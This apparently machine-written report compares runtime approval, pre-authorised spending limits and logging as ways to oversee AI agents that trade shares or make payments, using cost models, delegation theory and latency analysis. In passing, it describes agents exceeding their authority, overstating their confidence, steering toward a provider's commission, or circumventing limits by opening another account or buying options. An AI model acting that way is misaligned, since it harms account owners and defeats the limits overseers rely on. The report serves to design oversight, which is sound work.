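# Human approval, pre-authorised limits and logging for AI agents that trade and pay

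## Three ways to authorise an agent's trade or payment

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. Whoever runs an agent that places orders for shares, pays bills or buys goods has to decide how it gets permission to act, and there are three basic ways. Under *runtime approval*, a person must approve a specific action before the agent carries it out. A *pre-authorised envelope* is a set of limits that a person fixes in advance, within which the agent acts without asking. A *logged-only action* goes ahead without prior approval or a limit specific to that action, and the system records it for later review.

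Definitions of an agent vary slightly, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts agents with ordinary software, which receives clear consent through button clicks and completed forms. An agent may instead receive a sentence, a forwarded email or a photograph of an invoice, and must infer from it what its user has allowed.

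*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which Ruppert wrote for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists "trade execution agents" among the kinds of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. These agents analyse market conditions, generate strategies and execute transactions, with varying amounts of human oversight. The risks it describes include agents acting without human approval, agents exceeding the authority their user meant to give, and chains of reasoning that auditors struggle to follow. In each case, one of the three modes is missing or has failed.

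### The life of an order

In an invented example that ignores fees and tax, an agent manages a $10,000 share account whose owner wants half the money in company A and half in company B. A now trades at $40 and B at $20. The account holds 140 shares of A, worth $5,600, and 220 shares of B, worth $4,400. To restore the balance, the agent must sell 15 shares of A and buy 30 of B. Each order has a notional value (the total market value of the securities in it) of $600.

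At the proposal stage, the agent has worked out these two orders, but they have not left its own system. Software then checks each order against the cash and shares in the account and any limits on the agent. Next, the agent's system submits the orders to a broker. *Trade Execution* (2013), a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that online investors do not have a direct connection to the market, though they often assume they do. The broker chooses whether to send the order to an exchange, a dealer known as a market maker or an electronic matching network, or to fill it from the broker's own inventory. When someone takes the other side, the order is filled and the trade exists.

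After a trade, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so that neither depends on the other to pay, and offsets each firm's purchases against its sales, as DTCC's *Clearing & Settlement Services* describes for the US market. Settlement is the official transfer of the shares to the buyer and the cash to the seller. Since 28 May 2024, most US trades have settled one business day after the trade, under the rule described in the SEC's *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*, so a sale on Monday settles on Tuesday. An owner who spots a mistake on Monday evening will normally have to buy the shares back at the current price, even though the sale has not yet settled.

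Payments go through the same early stages as trades but have fewer stages overall. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that some payment agents require the customer to check and confirm the proposed action, while others run with no meaningful human review at the time of the transaction. In the UK, people generally have a right to know that a decision was automated and to request a human review, but the money may already have gone by the time a payment is reviewed.

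### The same trade under each mode

Under runtime approval, the agent shows the owner both orders and waits for a decision before submitting them. If the owner answers after twenty minutes and B has risen to $20.40, the 30 shares cost $612. Even without this pause, prices can change between appearing on screen and the order reaching the market, according to the SEC's guide, and waiting for approval gives them more time to change. The owner could set a maximum price with a limit order, but the order might never fill.

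With an envelope, the owner decides before the agent proposes anything. Suppose that on the first of the month the owner permits orders in A and B only, up to $700 per order and $1,500 per day, for thirty days. The two orders total $1,200, pass the checks and go straight to the broker.

Under logging alone, orders go out just as fast, and the system records what the agent proposed, what it sent and what filled. The owner reads the record that evening or at the end of the month. By then the orders have filled, so the owner can only make a correcting trade, give the agent a new instruction or end its access.

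The modes separate when the agent gets something wrong.

| Agent's error | Runtime approval | Envelope | Logged only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 300 shares of B instead of 30 ($6,000) | Owner can refuse | Software refuses: over $700 | Goes ahead unless the account lacks money or credit |
| Sends the purchase of B twice | Owner can refuse the repeat | Software refuses the repeat: day's total would reach $1,800 | Goes ahead unless the account lacks money or credit |
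| Buys company C | Owner can refuse | Software refuses: C is not permitted | Goes ahead |
| Sells 30 B and buys 15 A, the wrong way round | Owner can refuse | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The last row shows a weakness of envelopes. Both orders are in permitted shares and each is worth $600, yet they leave $6,200 in A and $3,800 in B, which doubles the gap the agent was supposed to close. Envelopes control the size and scope of trades but don't check whether a trade makes sense. A $1,500 daily total also permits $30,000 of orders over twenty trading days, three times the value of the account. An owner worried about that could cap the monthly total or the number of orders. South recommends a fixed limit on the number of operations for a related reason. When an agent's permission is withdrawn, the change may take time to reach every system that relies on it, and the limit bounds the damage until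 it does.

Runtime approval can catch a mistaken trade only if the owner reads the request. An owner who reads it will probably notice that the agent wants to sell the wrong share. After approving forty correct requests in a row, however, the owner may not read the next one, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

### Real systems mix the modes

Few designers choose one mode for everything, and products from brokers and payment networks already offer all three. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps such as making a payment. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions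 afterwards. A preset payment amount combines two modes, since the agent acts within an envelope below the threshold and needs runtime approval above it.

The rebalancing agent could work the same way. Orders up to $700 go through without approval, orders between $700 and $2,000 go to the owner for approval, software refuses anything larger, and the system logs all of it. Passing a proposed action to a person is called *escalation*. The designer also has to decide what happens when the owner is asleep. IMDA advises denying the action by default when the human supervisor is out of reach, which is cautious but leaves the account unbalanced.

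*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sorts human roles along a similar spectrum. An "approver" authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An "observer" monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits, an arrangement that combines pre-authorised limits with logging. Mills finds that accountability becomes harder to trace towards the observer end of the spectrum, especially where models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers.

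### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the policy debate uses an older vocabulary, in which a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined these terms for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, an operator oversees the weapon and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon acts without human input.

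Runtime approval puts a human in the loop, and logging alone leaves the human nearly out of the loop. Pre-authorised limits are harder to classify. Someone who watches the agent trade and can stop it is on the loop. If nobody watches, the only human input is the limits set in advance, and people disagree about what to call that. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on military AI, cites a former NATO secretary general who regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

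DiNapoli argues for dropping the "loop" vocabulary, partly because whether a person is in, on or outside the loop depends on where one draws it. He gives the example of a driver who steers with adaptive cruise control on, and so is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of managing its speed. Likewise, the owner of the share account is outside the loop of a single order but inside the loop of a month's trading. DiNapoli also objects that "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on approvals. Human Rights Watch had recognised part of this problem, and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to matter.

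### Meaningful human control

DiNapoli's replacement is *meaningful human control*, a standard that also comes from the weapons debate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the fullest philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

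The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that if these had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so would have mislabelled a husky in snow. A trading agent could have the same flaw. If it always sold whichever share rose last week, it might rebalance a portfolio correctly for months, then fail the first time that share was still the smaller holding.

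The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Although the name suggests record-keeping, an audit trail does not satisfy the condition, and even a complete log would fail if nobody understood the agent. Part of the condition's purpose is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to stop a bad outcome before it happens.

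A click on "approve" can fail both conditions. An owner who approves every request within a second would also approve a trade with buy and sell reversed, so the click adds nothing to tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a borrowed image of a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. The click can fail tracing because the owner may assume that the developer tested the agent thoroughly, while the developer, who knows its faults, assumes that the owner checks each order. Then nobody both understands the agent and takes responsibility for what it does. IMDA suggests watching for reflexive approvals by measuring how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Neither measure is conclusive, since a reviewer of a very good agent would also reject little.

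Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome through decisions made well before it happens. They reject in principle the demand, made by some writers on weapons, for a human decision just before each attack, though they doubt that existing military procedures ensure enough understanding. They add that a designer can improve control by simplifying the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A short list of permitted shares simplifies a trading agent's surroundings in much the same way. So carefully set limits may give more meaningful control than many hurried approvals.

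Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory of control from weapons to other activities that put basic rights such as life, physical integrity and privacy at stake. A $10,000 account is a smaller matter, so the theory may not carry over directly, but they allow the required responsiveness to vary with context, which could permit a lower standard. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. An agent that faithfully carried out its owner's plan to manipulate a share price could meet both conditions.

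### Latency, throughput and granularity

*Latency* here means the time that authorisation adds between an agent's proposal and its submission. It was twenty minutes in the approval example and close to zero in the other two. *Throughput* is the number of actions that can pass authorisation in a given time. A person who needs thirty seconds for each order can clear at most 120 an hour, however fast the agent works. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes to bids and budgets within seconds. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each change would need two and a half hours for three hundred of them. Speaking about agentic payments and trading in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

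*Granularity* is the unit that one authorisation covers. If the owner of the share account approves each order separately, they might approve the sale, miss the second request and be left with $600 in cash. Approving both orders as one plan avoids this. An authorisation can also cover a larger unit, such as a class of actions (any order in A or B under $700), a budget ($1,500 a day) or a whole strategy ("keep the halves equal"). Larger units mean fewer interruptions, but each approval covers more that the owner has not seen.

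Runtime approval can also become an envelope when one approval covers many later actions. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA uses as a case study, a user's approval to edit files lasts for the session, and an approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can still require fresh approval when a later command resembles a permitted one but looks suspicious. The design suits trading only in part, because a trader can't return to an earlier price the way a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

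The evidence needs to show which losses each mode prevents, how much latency it adds, and how much it reduces throughput and human control.

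## Models of when to ask, when to set limits and when only to record

Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of the choice between asking for approval, setting limits and only logging. These models show which inputs matter and roughly how much, but nobody knows the inputs precisely enough to use the models to set limits on a real account. The simplest model covers a single order, which the agent can either place itself or pass to a person.

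### The escalation threshold

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model an agent that makes a prediction, estimates its own chance of being right, and then either acts or escalates to a person. Escalating always takes some of the person's time. Acting causes no loss unless the agent is wrong, in which case it causes the full loss from the error.

Suppose a review takes $2 of the owner's time and a wrong order costs $40. If the agent has a 90% chance of being right, acting alone has an expected cost of $4 (10% of $40), so asking is cheaper. At 98%, the expected cost is 80 cents, so acting is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance of error is 5%, since 5% of $40 is $2. The agent should therefore act alone only if its chance of being right is above 95%. In general:

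threshold = 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided that the agent estimates its own accuracy correctly.

The threshold rises with order size because a mistake on a larger order costs more, while a review takes about the same time. The figures below use an assumed error cost of 5% of the order's notional value and the same $2 review cost.

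| Order size | Cost of an error | Agent should act alone if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | 0% (never worth asking) |
| $200 | $10 | 80% |
| $800 | $40 | 95% |
| $6,000 | $300 | 99.3% |
| $40,000 | $2,000 | 99.9% |

This partly justifies the common practice of requiring approval above a dollar amount. On these figures, an agent that is right 98% of the time should ask about any order above $2,000. An owner who lets orders of up to $700 through without approval is in effect treating the agent as about 94% reliable. But a single dollar threshold is only right if the agent is equally reliable on every kind of order. If it makes more mistakes with newly listed shares, the threshold for those should be lower.

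Overconfidence lowers the threshold in practice. An agent that overstates its accuracy by three percentage points will act alone when its true chance of being right is only 92%. Acting then costs $3.20 on average, while a review costs $2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises the more an agent overstates or understates its accuracy. They also found that real models misjudge their own accuracy in different ways.

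*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. At the best threshold, the average extra cost from bad self-estimates is at most the error cost multiplied by the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. Shaikh calls "confidently wrong" cases the central failure and tests their effect in a simulation by making 30% of the small model's failures look like successes. Overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases escalated fell from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help.

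DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also assume that escalation settles the matter, with no cost for a reviewer's mistakes. Shaikh escalates to a stronger model that can be wrong, so the threshold becomes the reviewer's accuracy minus (escalation cost ÷ error cost). With the same $2 escalation cost and $40 error cost, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold to 90%.

A person approving trades usually just accepts or refuses a proposed order rather than solving the problem afresh. If they stop 60% of wrong orders and never refuse a good one, a $2 review saves 60% of the expected error cost, and the threshold is about 92%. It is worth asking a less accurate reviewer less often.

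### Comparing the three modes

The threshold leaves out pre-authorised limits, so it can't show whether setting limits would be better than either asking or acting freely. The comparison below adds them. It is an original illustration, not a published model, and all its figures are invented except one catch rate.

Let *p* be the chance that an order is wrong and *L* the loss if nobody stops or corrects it. Asking for approval costs *c* per order in review time and delay, and the reviewer stops a share *q* of wrong orders. Pre-authorised limits cap the loss at *B* but also block some good trades, which costs *f* per order in forgone gains. Logging costs *m* per order in monitoring, and the owner recovers a share *r* of the loss after finding the mistake.

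The table uses *L* = $5,000, *c* = $3, *B* = $1,000, *f* = $5 and *m* = $1. The 13.6% catch rate comes from an experiment, described later, with people who approve agents' actions.

| Mode | Expected cost per order | If 1% of orders are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime approval, 60% catch rate | *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL* | $23.00 | $5.00 |
| Runtime approval, 13.6% catch rate | *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL* | $46.20 | $7.32 |
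| Envelope | *p* × (smaller of *L* and *B*) + *f* | $15.00 | $6.00 |
| Logged only, half the loss recoverable | *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *m* | $26.00 | $3.50 |
| Logged only, nothing recoverable | *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *m* | $51.00 | $6.00 |

With no control, an agent that gets 1% of orders wrong would lose an average of $50 per order. The envelope does best at that error rate because it removes four-fifths of the loss for $5. A reviewer would have to catch more than 76% of wrong orders to beat it. A reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate saves less than $4 per order after the cost of their time.

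The ranking depends heavily on forgone gains, which are hard to measure because they are profits on trades that never happened. If they were more than $13 per order instead of $5, asking the 60% reviewer would be cheaper than the envelope. If the worst loss on an order is $500, a $1,000 cap prevents no losses, but the owner still misses the profit on the good trades it blocks.

How much of a loss the owner can recover matters most for logging. An owner who finds 270 unwanted shares before the price has moved can sell them and lose very little, but may get nothing back from a payment to a fraudster. At the 1% error rate, logging beats the envelope if the owner can recover more than 72% of a typical loss. At the 0.1% error rate, logging beats both asking and limiting when only half is recoverable, because errors are so rare that their fixed costs outweigh the losses they prevent.

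Logging also has a benefit that the formula leaves out. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that monitoring today may determine the permissions an agent gets tomorrow. For example, an owner can use a month of records to judge whether the agent should have a higher limit.

Some of the simplifications make runtime approval look better than it is. The formula omits the harm from good orders that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and its catch rate stays constant however many requests arrive, although reviewers tire.

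### Learning the error rate

All of these results require a value for *p*, and finding one also costs money. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a system that asks a person to approve each action in a class until they have approved a set number in a row, then lets the agent carry out that class of actions alone. One rejection resets the count to zero, so the expected number of approvals is six to seven times the length of the required run. The agent needs an expected 202 approvals before it can write documentation unsupervised, and 965 before it can change business logic.

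The same formula gives a higher number for the trading illustration, where the owner needs 299 correct orders in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 1% would need about 1,900 approvals on average to produce such a run. Those approvals would cost about $5,800 at $3 each and take about nine months at ten orders a day. The owner could shorten this by pooling evidence from similar kinds of order, or by using a statistical method that doesn't discard the whole history after one mistake. None of this works if the reviewer misses errors, because a long run of approvals may then show only that nobody was reading the requests.

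### Mixing the modes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the share of actions an agent should take without review. If actions are alike and errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and nothing otherwise. If unreviewed errors feed into later actions, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the paper's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of actions without review. The model is conceptual and has no data on how fast errors spread, but the mechanism plausibly applies to trading. An agent that misreads its holdings once may base its next ten orders on the wrong figure.

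The other reason to mix modes is that orders differ in frequency and risk. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the burden of oversight from how often an agent reaches each kind of situation and whether that situation triggers escalation. Asking about a rare and dangerous kind of order adds little work compared with asking about a common one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar division by risk: logging for low-risk reading of data, automatic checks for medium-risk operations, and fresh approval from the owner for payments, deletions and other serious actions. That advice fits the illustration only if the owner catches a good share of the errors; otherwise, a payment cap would be more effective.

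### How tight to set a limit

The comparison took the $1,000 cap as given. Economists call the problem of choosing such a limit *optimal delegation*. A principal (here the owner) has to rely on an agent who knows more about the circumstances but wants something slightly different. The principal can't use bonuses or fines and can only choose which actions to permit, knowing that the agent will pick its own favourite among them. Kleiner (2022) traces the literature to work by Holmström in 1977. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the standard version of the model to Holmström and also to Melumad and Shibano.

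Suppose the right share of an account to invest in a fund is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent knows this share but the owner doesn't. The agent always prefers to invest 0.1 more than the right share, perhaps because its provider earns a commission. The loss is the square of the gap between the share the agent invests and the right share.

With no cap, the agent always invests 0.1 too much, and the loss is 0.0100. If the owner instead ignores the agent's knowledge and always invests half the account, the bias disappears, but the expected loss is 0.0833, more than eight times as high.

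The best rule lets the agent invest any share up to a cap of 0.9. When the right share is below 0.8, the cap has no effect and the agent invests 0.1 too much. When the right share is between 0.8 and 1, the agent invests 0.9, which ranges from 0.1 too much to 0.1 too little. The average loss in this upper range is a third of the loss below 0.8, and the overall expected loss is 0.0087.

More generally, if the agent's bias is *b*, and *b* is at most 1/2, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. The cap should equal the average of the right answers in the cases where it takes effect. A cap of *k* takes effect when the right answer is between *k* − *b* and 1, a range whose midpoint is (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. This equals *k* only when *k* is 1 − *b*. The best cap falls as the bias grows, and at *b* = 1/2 the agent has no useful freedom left.

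For a small bias, the ideal cap reduces the loss by only 13%, while an overly tight cap of 0.5 raises the same agent's expected loss to 0.0460, more than four times the loss with no cap. So an owner who mainly worries about a slight tendency to overtrade is better off with loose limits. Tight limits make more sense as protection against large errors, which this model leaves out.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterise the best set of permitted actions under much more general assumptions. They show that a single unbroken range is optimal when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise, the best set may have gaps.

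### Where an AI agent breaks the model

The textbook model assumes that the principal knows the size and direction of the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this assumption unrealistic for AI systems. The direction matters as much as the size, because if the agent in the example invested 0.1 too little rather than too much, the cap of 0.9 would never take effect and the owner would need a minimum instead.

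The general form of the advice holds under some of this uncertainty. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu judge limits by their worst case when the principal knows neither the circumstances nor the agent's preferences, and find that a single range is still optimal when the decision is one number, such as an amount to invest. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* adds that if the principal is sufficiently averse to large losses, the same cap should apply to every agent, whatever its bias. An owner can therefore justify using a simple cap more easily than setting it at any particular number.

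The owner of a new kind of account may have no idea which circumstances are likely. A study by He and colleagues looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss in this situation. The best fixed rule gives the agent full freedom if its bias is at most 1/2 and permits only a single action otherwise. Choosing the limits at random does better. For a bias of 1/2, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. A rule that permits only the action 1/4 a third of the time, and any action from 1/2 to 1 the rest of the time, reduces this to 0.1875.

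The best random rule always permits one low default action, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose ends vary. The gap stops the agent from going slightly above the default, because it needs a strong reason to jump to the higher range. But the benefit depends on the bias being large. For a bias of 0.1, He and colleagues' formula gives an improvement of about 0.01 per cent over full freedom, so few owners would want limits that change at random to get it.

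The models so far also assume that the agent always knows the right answer and errs only because its goals differ from the principal's. But an AI agent may share the principal's goals and still misread an invoice. Herrmann and colleagues therefore consider how well the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and which acts it has available. They prove that to trust an agent with every possible decision, a principal must regard its values and beliefs as almost perfectly aligned with their own. Trusting it with only one kind of decision requires much less alignment.

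Their example is a bet on rain. A principal who thinks rain is 50% likely consults an agent that will give either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. Whatever the price of the bet, letting the agent decide whether to take it is never worse than deciding without the agent's forecast, even though the two will sometimes disagree. If a ticket that pays $1 for rain costs 90 cents, for example, the agent will refuse it even when the principal, on hearing "60%", would want to buy. By the same reasoning, an owner could sensibly let an agent rebalance two shares without trusting it to choose new ones.

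The third item on their list, the acts available to the agent, is a problem for the idea of a set of permitted actions. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) assumes that the designer of an AI system does not know which actions the system can execute or what information it has about the world. A share-trading limit does little if the agent can also open a second account or buy an option that behaves like a much larger holding. The owner has to list what is permitted and block everything else, because a list of forbidden actions will miss actions nobody foresaw.

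### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026) formalise such a list in *Toward a Science of Intent*. Their *deterministic delegation envelope* is the set of actions that match what the user asked for, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method, and fall within the agent's authority. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it.

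Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by at most $200. It must use the current travel policy and flight listings less than 15 minutes old. Even then, it may only hold a fare, and needs approval to buy the ticket.

The four tests cover more than the size limits of an ordinary trading account. The reversed rebalancing trade in the earlier example passed every size limit but fails the first test. Software can check a trade against an instruction to keep two holdings equal by calculating the holdings after the trade. A request such as "make the account safer" leaves more to interpretation, so the system can only estimate whether a trade passes.

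Armesto and Kolb's *risk-sensitive envelope* handles these estimates by including an action only if its probability of passing all four tests meets a required level, which never falls as the action becomes more serious. They don't specify the level, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is one natural choice. For a $600 order where an error would cost $30 and a review costs $2, that threshold is about 93%. Even an order with a 98% chance of passing each test has only a 92% chance of passing all four if the tests are independent, so the agent should ask.

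A language model often estimates the probabilities, so the problem of overconfidence returns. Armesto and Kolb also propose measuring whether an envelope changes when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. They present the framework as a research agenda and report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether such envelopes prevent losses.

### Why each order can be safe and the total ruinous

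An agent with a limit of $100 per order can spend $10,000 by placing 100 orders, each of which passes the check. In the three-mode comparison, the envelope cost $15 per order, assuming that each error causes one capped loss of $1,000. If each error causes ten such losses, the cost rises to $105 per order and the envelope goes from the best option to the worst.

Armesto and Kolb prove that approving each step in a sequence is not enough to approve the whole sequence. Some combinations of actions are harmful because of their total, and others because of who performs each action. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. An envelope of pre-authorised limits therefore needs rules for the whole sequence as well as for each action.

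The two obvious rules for spending are a cumulative limit, which caps the total, and a rate limit, which slows the agent down. If a faulty agent places a $100 order every second, a cumulative limit of $1,500 a day stops it after 15 orders, even when nobody is watching. A rate limit of ten orders an hour holds the first hour's spending to $1,000, which gives someone time to notice, but on its own it lets the agent spend $10,000 in ten hours. The cumulative limit must also count orders that have been submitted but not yet filled. Otherwise the agent could submit 100 orders before the first one appeared in the total.

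*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) adds that totals are worth limiting because an owner can check them. In its model, a designer delegates to an AI system without knowing whether it shares the designer's goals. The designer can't tell how the system chooses which cases to act in, but can count those cases, and so fixes their share of the total.

In a trading version of Fudenberg and Liang's model, there are 100 possible trades, half of which would gain $10 and half of which would lose $10. If the owner has the agent make exactly 50, a well-aligned and well-informed agent picks the winners and gains $500, while a hostile one picks the losers and loses $500. If it makes exactly ten, the most it can gain or lose is $100. The limit reduces both the best and worst outcomes, so the right number depends on how much the owner fears the worst one. Fudenberg and Liang find that a cautious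 designer should rely on the agent only where the odds are close to even. Where nearly all trades of some kind are good, a simple rule captures most of the benefit without the risk.

Cumulative limits can also correct a bias that limits on single orders barely reduce. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that when an agent has a constant bias across many decisions, the best rule can be a ceiling on the weighted average of its actions. In the earlier investment example, suppose the agent makes 100 independent decisions at once and the owner requires the average investment to be at most 0.5. The agent would still like to invest 0.1 too much every time, but if it has to cut back to meet the limit, it loses least by cutting every investment by the same amount. Large investments therefore still go where they are most justified. The expected loss per decision falls to about 0.0008,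 roughly a tenth of the loss under the best cap on each decision.

This result depends on the owner knowing roughly what the total should be. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that when the owner doesn't know this, it is best, under certain symmetry conditions, to set limits for each decision separately. Real orders also arrive one after another, so an agent can use up its budget on Monday and have nothing left for a better opportunity on Thursday. Orders are not independent either. In a market crash, the agent may need to sell many holdings on the same day, and a limit based on a normal day's total would stop it partway through.

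## What approval costs in delay and reviewer workload

In the models so far, each approval has a flat cost of $2 or $3. The real cost depends on how far prices move while the agent waits and how many other requests the reviewer must handle.

### Price risk during a wait

Volatility is the standard deviation of a share's percentage price change, usually over a year. It grows with the square root of time, so a wait four times as long carries twice the risk. The figures below are for a share with 25% annual volatility and are based only on the hours when the US market is open.

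| Wait | One standard deviation of price | On a $10,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.02% | $2 |
| 5 minutes | 0.18% | $18 |
| 20 minutes | 0.36% | $36 |
| One trading day | 1.57% | $157 |

Prices stay within one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. The owner in the earlier example was very unlucky, because B rose 2% in twenty minutes, which would be more than five standard deviations for this share.

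These figures are risks, not expected losses. Over a few minutes a price is about as likely to fall as to rise, so a buyer who waits will sometimes pay $18 more and about as often $18 less. Across 100 such orders, placed at different times and worth $1 million in total, the gains and losses largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is about $180. Orders that wait together can also offset each other. If the whole market rises, an owner who is selling A and buying B gets more for A and pays more for B. The owner loses this protection if the two orders are approved at different times.

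A person may take much longer than five minutes to decide. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent, built on a language model, that ran on a practice account at live market prices. Each night the agent could propose changes to its own trading strategies, and for the first two and a half weeks Zhang, who operated it, had to approve each one. The six decisions took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours (over a weekend), with a median of 8.8 hours. When the agent later applied changes automatically, each took about two minutes. Six decisions by one person can't establish a typical delay, but a request that arrives at night will often wait until morning. Zhang considered the delay acceptable for a change of strategy.

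### When waiting costs money on average

Delay has an expected cost when the agent knows something that other traders will soon learn. Suppose it has news that should raise a share's price by 0.5%, spread evenly over the next hour. On a $10,000 order, a five-minute wait then costs about $4 and a twenty-minute wait about $17. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) finds a similar effect on a much shorter timescale, where a trader who can predict other people's orders gains less from doing so if they can't quickly cancel and replace their own.

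Delay also affects urgent hedges, trades that offset the risk of an existing holding, because the owner bears that risk until the hedge goes through. Over a five-minute delay, the change in value of a $200,000 holding has a standard deviation of about $360. The average price change is still zero, but delay costs money on average if a large fall would force the owner to sell at a bad price, because an equally large rise brings no matching benefit.

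Limit orders can also become stale. A market maker keeps limit orders open to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers shares of B at $20.01 when they are worth $20.00. If news raises their value to $20.05, a faster trader buys at the old price and the market maker loses 4 cents a share. If news lowers their value to $19.95, nobody buys, so the market maker has no gain to offset that loss.

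*The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading* (Moallemi and Sağlam, 2013) calculates the cost of stale orders for someone who has a few seconds to sell a share. Selling immediately earns the bid, the best price any buyer is offering. If an impatient buyer arrives, a limit order above the bid can earn more, by up to the spread, the gap between the bid and the lowest price sellers are asking. With no delay, the best strategy is to keep the order exactly one spread above the bid, moving it whenever the bid moves.

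With a delay, the new price reaches the market late. About half the time the bid has fallen in the meantime, which makes the order too expensive for the buyer. The seller therefore has to ask for slightly less, as a safety margin. For short delays, the share of the patient seller's extra earnings lost to delay is approximately:

(σ√Δt ÷ δ) × √ln(δ² ÷ 2πσ²Δt)

Here σ is the volatility in dollars, Δt is the delay and δ is the spread. The cost depends on how far the price typically moves during the delay compared with the spread, so it is highest for volatile shares and for heavily traded ones, which have narrow spreads. For Goldman Sachs shares in January 2010, Moallemi and Sağlam estimated the cost at about 20% for a half-second delay, roughly the reaction time of a very fast human trader, and 5% for a five-millisecond delay.

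They estimate that a human-speed trader in a share with a one-cent spread could save between $0.0015 and $0.0025 a share by cutting the delay to under a millisecond. That saving mattered to a hedge fund paying a commission of $0.0007 a share, but not to a retail investor paying up to $0.10. On the 45 shares in the rebalancing example, the saving would be at most 11 cents.

The formula doesn't extend to the minutes that a real approval takes. With the Goldman Sachs figures, it gives no answer for delays longer than about 3.4 seconds, because the price moves too far in that time. A seller who needs five minutes to approve each new price can't follow the strategy and may as well sell at the bid. But many exchanges offer pegged orders, which follow the bid automatically, so one approval covers every later change of price.

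Someone who rebalances once a month can wait a day for approval, because the delay risks a gain or loss of only about $9 on each $600 order, and the expected cost is close to zero. A market maker may need to change its prices many times a minute and loses money whenever it is late, so it couldn't stay in business if a person had to approve each change.

### The reviewer's queue

At 20 seconds each, a thousand orders take 5.6 hours to review, which just fits into the 6.5-hour US trading day, but only if the orders arrive evenly. When they don't, a queue forms.

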